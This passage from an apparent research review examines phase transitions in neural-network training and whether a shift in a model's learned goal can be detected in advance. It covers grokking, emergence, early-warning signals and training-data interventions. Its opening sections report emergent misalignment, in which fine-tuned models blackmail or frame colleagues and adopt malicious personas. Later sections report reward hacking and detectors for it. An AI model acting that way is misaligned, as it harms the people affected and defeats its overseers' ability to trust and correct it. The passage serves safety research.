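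The evidence for a new objective is mostly behavioural. Acts such as blackmail or framing a colleague look purposeful and went beyond anything in the training tasks, but a model imitating a malicious character could also produce them, so they do not show whether the model has a new objective. Wang and colleagues restored alignment with only 120 examples of secure code, which fits a change of emphasis better than a deeply embedded goal. However, Rao and colleagues' experience with answer lengths is a reason to be cautious about such quick fixes.

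Other accounts don't fit neatly into either reading. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues against treating models like people and explains the effect through similarities in the training data. Clarke and colleagues' results give this explanation some support, because clean data also strengthened a hidden trigger in a small image classifier, which has no personas.

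If a learned objective is the goal that behaviour appears to pursue, it can change under either reading. The difference matters for prediction because, if fine-tuning selects a persona, the outcome depends on what the model learned in pretraining as well as on the new data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning explained 20 to 50% of the later variation in alignment between questions. It also found that misalignment usually increased as the training loss fell. Varying the learning-rate schedule did not produce a solution that fitted the bad data equally well and was clearly better aligned.

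No solvable model predicted emergent misalignment. Free-energy arguments would suggest that fine-tuning produces the broad solution because it is simpler than the narrow one. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues cite experiments by Anna Soligo and others in which the broad solution was easier to reach. But Nadaf looked for unusually flat directions in the loss, which would lower the local learning coefficient λ, and found none. The loss rose with the square of the distance along every persona direction tested, and generally more steeply than along random directions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still lists as an open question why narrow training generalizes so broadly.

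## What the cases share, and which assumptions fail for large models

Theorists derived the sudden change from exact equations in the first few of the nine cases, but researchers have only observed it in the last two.

| Case | Control parameter | Order parameter | Competing solutions | Type of change | Derived or observed | Does more data lead to the intended solution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
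| Binary perceptron | Data ratio α | Overlap with the teacher | Mediocre students; the teacher's weights | First-order | Derived | Yes, after a delay |
| Committee machine | Examples per weight; training time | Specialization Δ | Average of the teacher's units; a match for each unit | First-order or continuous, depending on the units | Derived | Yes, but wide networks can stay stuck |
| Attention layer | Data ratio α | Positional and semantic overlaps | Position; meaning | First-order | Derived | Yes, if the teacher is mainly semantic and training finds the better minimum |
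| Grokking | Data, noise or width | Overlap of single neurons with the teacher | Memorization or unchanged features; a general method | First-order for single neurons in theory; unsettled in transformers | Final state derived, delay observed | Yes, above a critical amount |
| Shortcut | Shortcut's correlation with the label | Weights on the two features | Shortcut; intended rule | Smooth in the weights, abrupt in the answers | Derived | Only if the intended rule scores better in training |
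| Cheese-seeking mouse | Number of episodes | Regret, together with λ | Corner; cheese | Bayesian in theory, dynamical in training | Formula derived, but the observed stages do not match it | Yes, if some situations distinguish the goals |
| In-context regression | Number of tasks; training time | Gap between errors on new and old tasks | Memorizing; general method | Continuous | Derived for linear attention, fitted for full transformers | More tasks do; longer training on few tasks does the opposite |
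| Reward hacking | Network size; training time | Share of hacks, or true reward | Honest work; exploit | Unsettled | Observed | No, if the exploit pays better |
| Emergent misalignment | Fine-tuning steps; share of bad data | Share of misaligned answers | Helpful assistant; malicious persona or goal | Unsettled | Observed | Clean data often helps but can strengthen a hidden trigger |

Most of the changes explained so far come from the same trade-off. A model keeps a simple solution until there is enough data for another solution's better fit to outweigh its extra complexity or rarity.

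This trade-off can shift a model towards the solution its designers want or away from it. In the perceptron and the gridworld, the intended solution is more complex but fits better, so the model learns it later. In-context regression with a moderately small pool of tasks instead starts with the simpler general method, which memorization then replaces. To predict the direction of a change, we need to know which solution is simpler and which scores better in training.

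Several changes do not fit the pattern. A model may learn a shortcut because the shortcut scores better from the start, or because training finds it faster, as in the XOR task. In one account of grokking, a memorizing mechanism and a general one both fit the training data, and the general one is eventually favored because it is more efficient, but it forms slowly. The plateaus of online training end when a small asymmetry has grown large enough, without a crossing of free energies, and the onset of reward hacking looks similar in simulations. For emergent misalignment, there is mixed evidence that the broad solution is simpler than the narrow one.

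The exact results also depend on assumptions that large models violate. Some of these violations matter much more than others.

### Random, uncorrelated inputs

In most of the solvable models, the components of an input are independent random numbers, often drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Real pixels and words are strongly correlated, and networks typically use the simpler correlations first. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) found that image classifiers first use the mean and covariance of their inputs, and later use higher-order statistics, which describe how three or more components vary together. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) found a similar order in transformers trained on natural language, which learned interactions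 among a few tokens before interactions among many.

Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance would contain only the first part of this structure. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) reports a direct test with artificial data that match the real data only in low-order statistics. Networks did well on such data early in training, then lost this ability. It is less certain why networks learn low-order statistics first. *Position* (2026) points out that networks may learn the most frequent patterns first, and that frequent patterns in nature may happen to be simple.

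The best reply to this objection is **universality**, meaning that a result holds for a wide range of input distributions. A hidden unit responds only to a weighted sum of its inputs. If the weights are spread over many independent inputs, this sum is nearly normal by the central limit theorem, whatever the distribution of each input.

Gheissari and Jagannath (2025), in *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent*, proved a theorem of this kind for online training. It covers models whose loss depends on the inputs only through a fixed number of weighted sums. For independent inputs with a given mean and variance, the order parameters of such a model follow the same equations whether or not the inputs are Gaussian. The starting weights and the teacher's weights must be spread out, with none much larger than 1/√d in d dimensions.

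The equations can change if the starting weights are concentrated on a few inputs. For example, if all the weight is on one input that is always +1 or −1, the weighted sum is also +1 or −1, which is far from normally distributed. Gheissari and Jagannath also proved that random fluctuations around fixed points generally depend on the input distribution. These fluctuations help training escape from an unstable fixed point, so the length of a plateau may depend more on the input distribution than the course of training after it does.

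Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, examined when Gaussian stand-ins for the data, with the same mean and covariance, correctly predict a trained model's error. Their derivation relies on the conjecture that the model's output on a new input is roughly the sum of a Gaussian random number and the input's component along the average learned weights, so the output is not Gaussian if the data are not Gaussian in that direction. In one simulation with 30 input variables, each with a two-peaked distribution, and 50 training examples, the Gaussian stand-in predicted the error correctly for squared loss but not for a mix of squared and absolute error.

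Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, similarly found that for clustered data, whether a single Gaussian is enough depends on how the target rule lines up with the clusters. Universality is therefore least reliable when the learned weights align with real structure in the data, as they do when a network learns useful features. The analysis by Yaakoubi and colleagues is also limited to convex losses, which have no separate minima and so no metastable states.

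More realistic models of data and networks extend the theory. *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* (2023) replaces the single Gaussian with a mixture of Gaussians and covers some data produced by generative networks. *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks* (2020) supports a similar replacement with proofs for simple generators and experiments on deep ones. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026) follows training in networks whose width grows in proportion to the input dimension. These results make the simplest models more credible as descriptions of shallow networks, but they do not cover deep transformers trained on text.

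### A teacher within the student's reach

The binary perceptron can jump to zero error because one setting of its weights matches the teacher exactly. A language model's training text comes from a vast number of writers with different knowledge and aims, and no setting of the model's weights matches all of them exactly. The jump to perfect generalization therefore has no direct counterpart in language models.

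Other transitions do not require a perfect student. In the attention model, no student can reproduce the teacher's mixture of position and meaning, yet the best solution still jumps between attending by position and attending by meaning. The free-energy formula for reinforcement learning can also be used to compare two imperfect policies, although its conditions are then harder to verify.

The lack of a known teacher matters more in practice, because nobody can then calculate the error of a solution the student has not yet found, or the threshold at which that solution would become the best.

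### Many tasks at once

Solvable models usually have one task, but a language model learns a huge number of facts and skills at once. Its average loss falls smoothly with model size and training time, roughly as a power law. At first, this seems to be evidence against sudden transitions.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, showed how the two can fit together. They suppose that a network's knowledge comes in discrete skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently used skills first. If the k-th skill is needed in a share of examples

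p_k proportional to k^(−1−ν)

and each missing skill costs the same extra loss whenever it is needed, then the avoidable loss after n skills is the sum of the remaining shares. This sum falls approximately as n^(−ν), a smooth power law.

With ν = 0.4, doubling the number of skills lowers the avoidable loss by 24%, but the 1,001st skill lowers it by only 0.04%. The network can therefore acquire that skill abruptly without a visible change in the average loss.

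Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 subtasks. In each one, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law. Networks learned individual subtasks suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly.

In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024), each skill follows an S-shaped curve. The share of skill k learned by time t is

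u_k(t) = 1 / [1 + (1/u₀ − 1) exp(−g p_k t)]

where u₀ is the starting share and g sets the overall speed. The time at which a skill is half learned is therefore inversely proportional to its frequency. For the frequencies in their experiments, where ν = 0.6, the second skill should take 3 times as long as the first, and the fifth 13 times as long. After fitting one constant to a network that learned a single skill, Nam and colleagues successfully predicted when a two-layer network would acquire each of five. The prediction also worked for a small transformer. But the input stated which skill each example required, so the skills were separate by design.

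*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proved a similar result without assuming that skills develop independently. The teacher has many hidden units that point in perpendicular directions, and the output weight of unit p is proportional to p^(−β). The student learns each unit in a short interval around a time proportional to p^β, apart from logarithmic factors. A learned unit no longer contributes to the error, so it hardly interferes with the others. For β = 1, the tenth unit takes about ten times as long as the first, and the total squared error falls roughly as 1/t until the student runs out of hidden units.

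Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for Pythia language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters. On some tokens the loss dropped at a single model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. This could mean that most predictions draw on several skills, or that the skills are not discrete.

Other experiments have found sudden changes hidden by smooth loss curves. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split changes in loss by training example and by direction in weight space, then grouped examples whose loss changed in similar ways. In a model that learned to add three-digit numbers, loss curves for whole examples showed when it learned each digit position. Splitting them by direction also showed when it learned to carry. The method also found hidden breakthroughs in an English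 language model. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports that the smooth loss of a BERT-style model hid clear transitions in how it handled phrases.

Neither kind of evidence shows that skills are indivisible. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) notes that a jump on one task could reflect a single reusable computation or several partial ones. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model predicts that loss falls faster with the number of parameters than with training steps in the range the paper considers. A rival model in which the two rates are equal seems to fit published scaling laws better, though both models fail in other cases.

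A loss curve can therefore stay smooth through many abrupt changes, including changes of goal. A change that altered the loss by 1 on one token in 10,000 would move the average by only 0.0001.

### Training that never reaches equilibrium

The free-energy results assume equilibrium. Huang and Deng explain that the noise in stochastic gradient descent acts roughly like a temperature proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. But this noise tends to be strongest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply. Even after the loss stops falling, the weights can keep circulating instead of settling into equilibrium. As the learning rate falls towards the end of a run, the network can also freeze in whatever solution it has reached.

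Departures from equilibrium affect how long a metastable state lasts. In standard physics, the escape time grows exponentially as the temperature falls. Huang and Deng cite a calculation by Mori and colleagues in which the escape rate under squared loss is instead a power of the learning rate, which plays the role of temperature. If escape takes 10,000 steps, halving the temperature lengthens it to about 100 million under the exponential law, but only to 80,000 under a power law with exponent 3. Ersoy and Wiesner's experiments on linear networks followed the exponential law, so the right formula seems to depend on the network and the kind of noise.

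Transitions can still occur out of equilibrium, however. The equations for online training describe plateaus and sudden drops without assuming equilibrium. Huang and Deng also report phase transitions in exact solutions for simple linear networks with realistic training noise. The equilibrium threshold is therefore more useful for identifying which solutions compete than for predicting when a particular run will switch.

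### Data that depend on the agent

In the teacher-student models, new examples come from the same distribution whatever the student does, but an agent's actions affect what it encounters. An agent that never opens a certain door never meets the situations behind it, however common they are in the environment. The share q of distinguishing situations then changes with the policy, so the control parameter depends on the order parameter. This feedback can make a change steep even without competing valleys.

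The RL perceptron includes rewards but not this feedback, because its inputs do not depend on its decisions. Elliott and colleagues' method of reweighting episodes from an earlier policy is right on average but can be very noisy for long sequences. If a new policy makes each token in a 1,000-token answer 1% more probable, the whole answer gets a weight of about 21,000, so a few such answers could dominate the estimate.

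### Starting weights that are not random

A randomly initialized student has almost no overlap with any particular rule. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already has many strategies, and its overlap with some of them may be large. In the committee machine, raising the initial specialization from 0.01 to 0.3 would cut the plateau to about a quarter of its length. If the growth rate is instead proportional to the square of the overlap, the same change would make the plateau about 40 times shorter. A fine-tuned model could thus change far sooner than calculations for random weights suggest.

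The equations can often handle a different starting point. The theory of the binary perceptron, for instance, covers both uninformed students and students that begin near the teacher. For a language model, we lack a list of the strategies it already has and a measure of how close it is to each. The internal features linked to malicious personas are a first step towards such a measure. Pretrained weights also need not be spread out in the way Gheissari and Jagannath's theorem requires, so universality may fail from the beginning.

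### An order parameter known in advance

Every calculation in the early cases starts from a few numbers that summarize the network, called order parameters. This becomes difficult as networks get wider. Cui (2024), in *High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks*, brings many solvable models, including simple attention layers, into one framework, but all of them have a fixed number of hidden units. For much wider networks, *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) assumes that the order parameters take definite values throughout training, which mathematicians have proved only for two-layer networks with few hidden units. In the model of Ren and colleagues, the number of teacher units can grow with the input dimension, and when it does, no finite set of order parameters describes all of training.

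Goals pose a more basic problem. For the mouse, a natural order parameter is how often it goes to the cheese in situations where the two candidate goals would lead to different behavior. Calculating this requires knowing both goals. Nobody can list all the goals a language model might acquire, so we can't define an order parameter that would register every possible change.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, follow Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell in describing a suitable summary as a simple internal mechanism that tracks an ability, changes the behaviour when researchers alter it, and predicts the behaviour without further details of the weights. The persona feature in GPT-4o meets the first two conditions fairly well for emergent misalignment. It is unclear whether it meets the third, since other features also contribute and misaligned answers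 can depend on the exact wording of a prompt.

With Kangaslahti and colleagues' method, researchers can sometimes find a transition without naming a skill in advance. They need checkpoints from the training run, and someone still has to work out what each group of examples has in common. The method can supply candidates for an order parameter, but not the equation that the parameter obeys.

### Suddenness that comes from axes and metrics

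Some changes look sudden only because of how researchers plot them. The curve t/(t + 1,000), where t is the training step, rises fastest at the start and then slows. On a logarithmic time axis, it looks flat at first and then climbs in an S-shape around step 1,000. In the best-known grokking run, accuracy on the test entries rose mainly between step 100,000 and step 1 million. This rise takes up the last sixth of a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1, but nine tenths of a linear axis. The long delay after the network fits its training data is real, but the improvement that follows is gradual.

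Not every reported transition depends on a logarithmic axis. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* describes abrupt changes in word statistics, visible on a linear axis, as a model trained on Shakespeare began to produce whole words. This is weak evidence because it comes from one model with only 3.6 million parameters.

Scoring can have a similar effect. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines emergent abilities as those absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many such jumps come from all-or-nothing metrics. If an answer counts only when all L of its tokens are right, and each is right with probability p independently of the others, accuracy is p^L. The table shows an invented example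 in which answers have ten tokens and a tenfold increase in model size halves the loss per token.

| Relative model size | Loss per token | Chance that one token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 45% | 0.03% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 67% | 2% | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 82% | 14% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 90% | 37% | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% | 0.5 |

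The smallest model would probably score zero on a 200-question test, and the ability would seem to appear suddenly, even though the average number of wrong tokens falls steadily throughout.

Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy rose sharply with model size, but the number of digits that had to be corrected fell smoothly. With enough test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. When they rescored one model family with a continuous metric, its jumps disappeared.

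This explanation does not cover every case. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear once the pretraining loss falls below a certain value, and that this tipping point remains under continuous metrics. Berti and colleagues conclude that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps, while others persist as reorganizations inside the network or as a split between runs that succeed and runs that fail.

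The choice of metric cannot explain the first-order transitions in the perceptron, the committee machine and the attention layer, because their overlaps jump despite being continuous measures. The shortcut model is closer to the account of Schaeffer and colleagues, since its answers switch abruptly but its weights do not.

An all-or-nothing metric can still be appropriate for safety. If a harmful plan works only when ten steps in a row succeed, its success rate rises as steeply as the fourth column of the table, even if the reliability of each step improves smoothly.

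## Whether a coming shift can be detected in advance

Nobody can calculate when a large model will shift, although physicists can do so for the solvable models. A formula fitted to past training runs, like the one for the cheese-seeking mouse, may not hold for new ones. Developers would have to look for warning signs during training.

Physics predicts warning signs only for some transitions. Before a continuous transition, a system fluctuates more and recovers more slowly from disturbances. Before a first-order jump, it may do neither, and the timing of the jump in a single run depends partly on chance.

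### Slow recovery before a continuous transition

Let x be an order parameter with free energy

f(x) = ½rx² + ¼x⁴.

For positive r there is a single valley at x = 0, which splits in two when r falls below zero. Suppose that x moves downhill at a speed equal to the slope, while noise of temperature T keeps disturbing it. Near x = 0 the x⁴ term is negligible, so

dx/dt = −rx + noise.

Without noise, a disturbance x₀ shrinks as x₀ exp(−rt), so recovery takes about 1/r. With noise, the probability of x is proportional to exp(−f/T), so x is normally distributed with variance T/r. The correlation between two readings of x a time s apart is exp(−rs).

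| r | Recovery time | Variance, in units of T | Correlation between readings one unit of time apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 0.99 |

Physicists call this **critical slowing down**. *TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026) applies the idea to electricity networks and lists ecological shifts, climate tipping points and epileptic seizures among earlier applications.

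The slowing also makes the signs hard to measure. If recovery takes 100 training steps, a window of 1,000 steps contains only about ten independent readings, and a variance estimated from so few has a typical error of 45%. Training may also move r through zero before x has time to respond. The fluctuations grow only in the direction that is about to change, so a researcher who tracks an unrelated quantity will not see this growth.

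*Early warning signals for phase transitions in networks* (Goltsev and Dorogovtsev, 2026) examines when a large connected cluster appears or disappears in networks of linked nodes, not neural networks. A strong rise in the network's sensitivity to small changes warns of a continuous transition, or of a jump accompanied by growing fluctuations. But in a finite network the transition is smooth, which makes the critical point hard to predict.

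### Why a jump can come without warning

The argument above works because the valley that the system occupies becomes flat. In a first-order transition, a different valley becomes deeper, and the occupied one can stay almost as it was. The binary perceptron at high temperature shows how little may change. Differentiating its free energy twice gives the curvature of the poor valley at overlap R:

f″(R) = [1 − aR / (π√(1−R²))] / (1−R²)

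where a is the effective amount of data. The variance of the overlap is 1/(N f″) in a student with N weights.

| Effective data a | Curvature of the poor valley | Variance, compared with no data |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1.70 (the perfect student becomes the best solution) | 0.93 | 1.1 |
| 2.0 | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| 2.08 (just below the spinodal) | 0.16 | 6.2 |

At the crossing, the variance is only 8% larger than it would be without any data. The curvature depends on weight settings close to the student's own, which contain no information about the depth of a valley elsewhere. If the student stays in the poor valley, a warning does appear near the spinodal, where that valley flattens, but the perfect student becomes the better solution long before then.

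Noise can also push a student over the hill before the valley flattens. If the chance of escape is 1 in 10,000 at every step, the average wait is 10,000 steps, but one run in ten escapes within about 1,050 steps and one in ten takes more than 23,000. Someone who knew both valleys exactly could calculate these odds but not the step at which a particular run will jump.

The end of a plateau is easier to predict when a small asymmetry grows to cause it. In the committee machine, the logarithm of the specialization Δ rises linearly long before the error falls. For other networks, researchers have looked for a quantity that behaves like Δ.

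### Progress measures in grokking

A **progress measure** is a number, computed from a network's internals, that changes gradually while a new mechanism forms. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) built two for a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the possible input pairs. They first worked out how the trained network adds. It represents numbers as points on circles, adds them by rotation, and scores the possible answers using waves of only five frequencies.

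The first measure is the network's loss when the researchers keep only these five frequencies in its output. The second is its loss on the training examples when the researchers remove those frequencies, which shows how much the network still relies on memorization. Both began to reveal the new mechanism after about 1,400 passes through the data. The test loss stayed high for about 8,000 more passes, until about pass 9,400, then dropped suddenly as weight decay removed what remained of the memorized solution.

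The researchers could see that lead only in hindsight, because they needed the finished network to know which frequencies to track. The measures also did not show how far the mechanism had to develop before test performance would change. Nanda and colleagues say they lack a general criterion for predicting the timing.

Later work has looked for signals that require less knowledge of the solution. According to *ILDR* (2026), the overall size of the weights usually shifts at or after the transition, and measures based on the spectrum of the weight matrices give little advance notice. The paper proposes tracking how clearly the network's internal representations separate the different answers. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) extends earlier experiments on modular arithmetic to bracket matching and to translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions.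 In the earlier experiments, a measure of curvature at right angles to the main path of training began to rise 600 to 1,600 steps before generalization and increased 10- to 1,000-fold. Blocking movement in these directions prevented grokking, but increasing the curvature did not make it happen sooner, so higher curvature is not sufficient to cause it.

Much of this may not carry over to large models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings have failed. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that no study has shown that the quantitative results transfer to large-scale pretraining. They also describe similar lead times in language models. In one model, attention to syntax formed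 before scores on a grammar test improved, and in another, circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau in factual knowledge.

### Complexity during training

Researchers can estimate the local learning coefficient λ without knowing what the network is about to learn. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked λ in a language model with about 3 million parameters and a regression transformer with about 50,000. They divided training into stages where the λ curve was briefly level, then checked whether anything else had changed. The table shows the language model's stages.

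| Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | To predict the next token from the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | To use positions and common short phrases |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | To attend to the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | To continue patterns from earlier in the text, using induction heads |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

Most stages thus matched a real change, including some that were hard to see in the loss. But the signal appeared during the changes rather than before them, and a plateau in the curve is recognizable only once λ has started to move again. The researchers also had to establish separately what each change in λ meant. The clearest precursor came from a different measurement, which showed that the attention heads that later formed the induction circuit had begun to work together in the second stage, before any measurable change in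 the model's outputs or attention patterns.

There is little evidence from larger models. In Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, who co-authored the study, mentions preliminary results in which GPT-2 Small (160 million parameters) went through broadly similar stages. He trusts changes in the estimated λ more than its absolute values, and says it is unclear whether the theory's phase transitions matter in very large models. Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet used λ to predict a transition before it happened.

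The perceptron calculation suggests one reason why a coming shift may be hard to detect. Estimates of λ use only weights close to the current ones, so they describe the valley the network occupies and can't reveal a better solution in a separate one.

### Sensitivity to the training data

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, propose measuring how a network would respond to a slightly different mix of training data. Suppose that a small share h of the data comes from another source, such as computer code, and that this changes the loss at weights w by hΔL(w). The equilibrium probability of w is then proportional to

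exp(−nβ[L(w) + hΔL(w)])

apart from the prior, where n is the number of examples and β is an inverse temperature. Let φ be any quantity that depends on the weights, for instance how much the loss rises when one attention head is varied. Differentiating its average with respect to h and dividing by nβ gives the **susceptibility**

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

The right-hand side is a covariance under the original data, so researchers can calculate the response without retraining the network. They only need to measure how φ and ΔL vary together as noise moves the weights.

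Susceptibility is closely related to critical slowing down. In the one-variable model, a small constant force h moves the bottom of the valley to x = h/r, so the susceptibility is 1/r. Like the variance, it grows without limit as the transition approaches. In principle, a rising susceptibility to some kind of data could warn of a continuous change.

Baker and colleagues measured susceptibilities in a trained 3-million-parameter transformer to find its structure, but did not test whether these measurements can be used to detect a coming shift. The patterns of response distinguished the heads in the induction circuit from the other heads. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model, and found responses to hundreds of patterns in text. In practice, susceptibilities, like λ, are estimated by sampling only weights near the current ones.

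### Steering a shift without forecasting it

χ gives the change in a network's structure for each change in the data. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) invert it to find the change in the data that should produce a desired structure. They first tested this on the induction circuit in the small language model. Giving no weight to the tokens most closely linked to the circuit almost entirely prevented it from forming. Giving those tokens four times the normal weight made it form sooner, and often produced three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

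Wang and Murfet's second experiment is closer to the problem of learned objectives. They trained transformers to recognize correctly nested parentheses, but left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order. Every training example therefore fits two rules, one that checks the nesting and one that only compares the two counts.

With the original data, the models classified an average of 31% of the omitted sequences correctly, and most had learned to count. Wang and Murfet calculated which training examples raised λ for one rule more than for the other, then added more of them. In one case, they added sequences that were correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses. All 100 models trained on this mixture learned to count, and their average accuracy on the omitted sequences fell to 0.4%. The opposite intervention raised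 average accuracy only to 50%. It was meant to make the counting rule more complex, but mainly made the nesting rule simpler.

Both rules gave the same answer on every added example. For the mouse, this would be like making the corner less appealing without ever moving the cheese. However, Wang and Murfet needed networks that had already learned each rule to calculate the intervention. They also set the data mixture before training and leave adjustments during a run to future work.

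### Signals from outputs and from weaker models

A model's outputs are easier to monitor than its internals, but they tend to signal a shift late. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* tracked the text from its Shakespeare model over 600 epochs with five random seeds. It compared the number of correct words in each 21-word window with the distribution expected if correct words occurred at random. The difference rose sharply between epochs 230 and 250. The average length of correct words climbed from 1.5 to 2.5 characters in the same period, so the statistic gave no advance warning. In fine-tuning, the gradient norm peaks before behaviour changes, which may provide an earlier signal, but a peak is recognizable only after it has passed.

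Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, made forecasts from models that could not yet do a task. They used checkpoints of language models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters and found that fine-tuning on a task made the ability appear in weaker models. More fine-tuning data moved its appearance further back. They modelled performance as flat until the pretraining loss falls to a value E and rising in a straight line after that, with

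E = k (log D)^p + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, p and C are constants fitted to the results. Reducing D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which the ability should appear without fine-tuning. Pretraining loss follows predictable trends, so this also indicates roughly how much computing power will be needed.

On four standard benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value, and in some cases the method worked with models trained on a quarter of the necessary computing power. This counts as a forecast because the fit excluded models that already had the ability. But the method requires a specified task and examples to train on. Fine-tuning a small model on an unwanted goal would show how easily it can learn that goal, but not whether ordinary training will lead a larger model to adopt it.

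Changes in a model's character may be detectable earlier in its training data than in its behaviour. "Persona Vectors: Monitoring and Controlling Character Traits in Language Models" describes directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as malice or a tendency to flatter. Once researchers have named a trait, they can measure how strongly training examples point along its vector and flag data likely to induce the trait before fine-tuning begins.

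### How much runs differ

Even a correct threshold may not determine what a particular run will do. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many network sizes, the results fell into two groups, successes and failures. As networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. Depending on the seed, the same experiment could show smooth or sudden improvement with size.

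Suppose networks of three increasing sizes have a 20%, 50% and 80% chance of success, and a developer trains one of each. The first success comes at the middle size in 40% of cases and at the largest in 32%. In 20% of cases, a larger network fails after a smaller one has succeeded. If the developer repeated the experiment, the apparent threshold could be very different, even though the underlying chances were the same.

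The two groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure based on loss, so they were not an effect of all-or-nothing scoring. Two groups would also be expected near a first-order transition, though they do not prove that one occurred. One change was abrupt across the whole population of runs. Success first became possible at three layers or two attention heads per layer, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

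Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its final attention layer and output layer to random values 80 times and continued training each copy on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, and above 20% all of them learned the format. A model three times as large learned it reliably from the 10% mixture.

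Full pretraining may vary less from run to run. Barez and colleagues cite a comparison of complete language-model training runs in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages, though some runs differed substantially. Near a threshold, however, a useful forecast would have to be a probability, which a single trial run would estimate poorly.

### Alarms that fire too often

A working detector could still be of little use. If many of the things a large model learns involve a sudden change, the detector would flag changes constantly without indicating which ones matter.

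Defenders of the approach reply that transitions differ in size and the largest are the easiest to detect. Murfet expects few changes to affect every part of a model. Most would be confined to some of the weights and some kinds of input, so they would hardly show in a measurement of the whole network. Hoogland and colleagues also expect only large-scale changes, such as the start of in-context learning, to produce distinct stages in λ.

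A detector tuned to large transitions would avoid constant alarms, but it would miss small ones, and a change of goal that affects behaviour only in rare situations could be a small transition. Researchers can also estimate λ for a single attention head or a particular kind of data. This makes smaller changes visible, but researchers must then decide which parts of the model and which data to examine.

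Barez and colleagues report that a statistical model based on signals such as falling output diversity predicted future reward hacking with a score of 0.82, meaning that it ranked a case that led to hacking above one that did not 82% of the time. If the model's ratings of dangerous and harmless cases follow bell curves of equal width, an alarm set to catch 80% of the dangerous cases would also sound in about 33% of the harmless ones. Among 1,000 checkpoints of which 10 precede hacking, the alarm would sound about 330 times, and 8 of those alarms would be correct.

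Such an alarm would be nearly useless as a reason to stop training. Developers could still use it to choose which checkpoints to test more thoroughly, since testing a third of them would cover eight of the ten dangerous ones.
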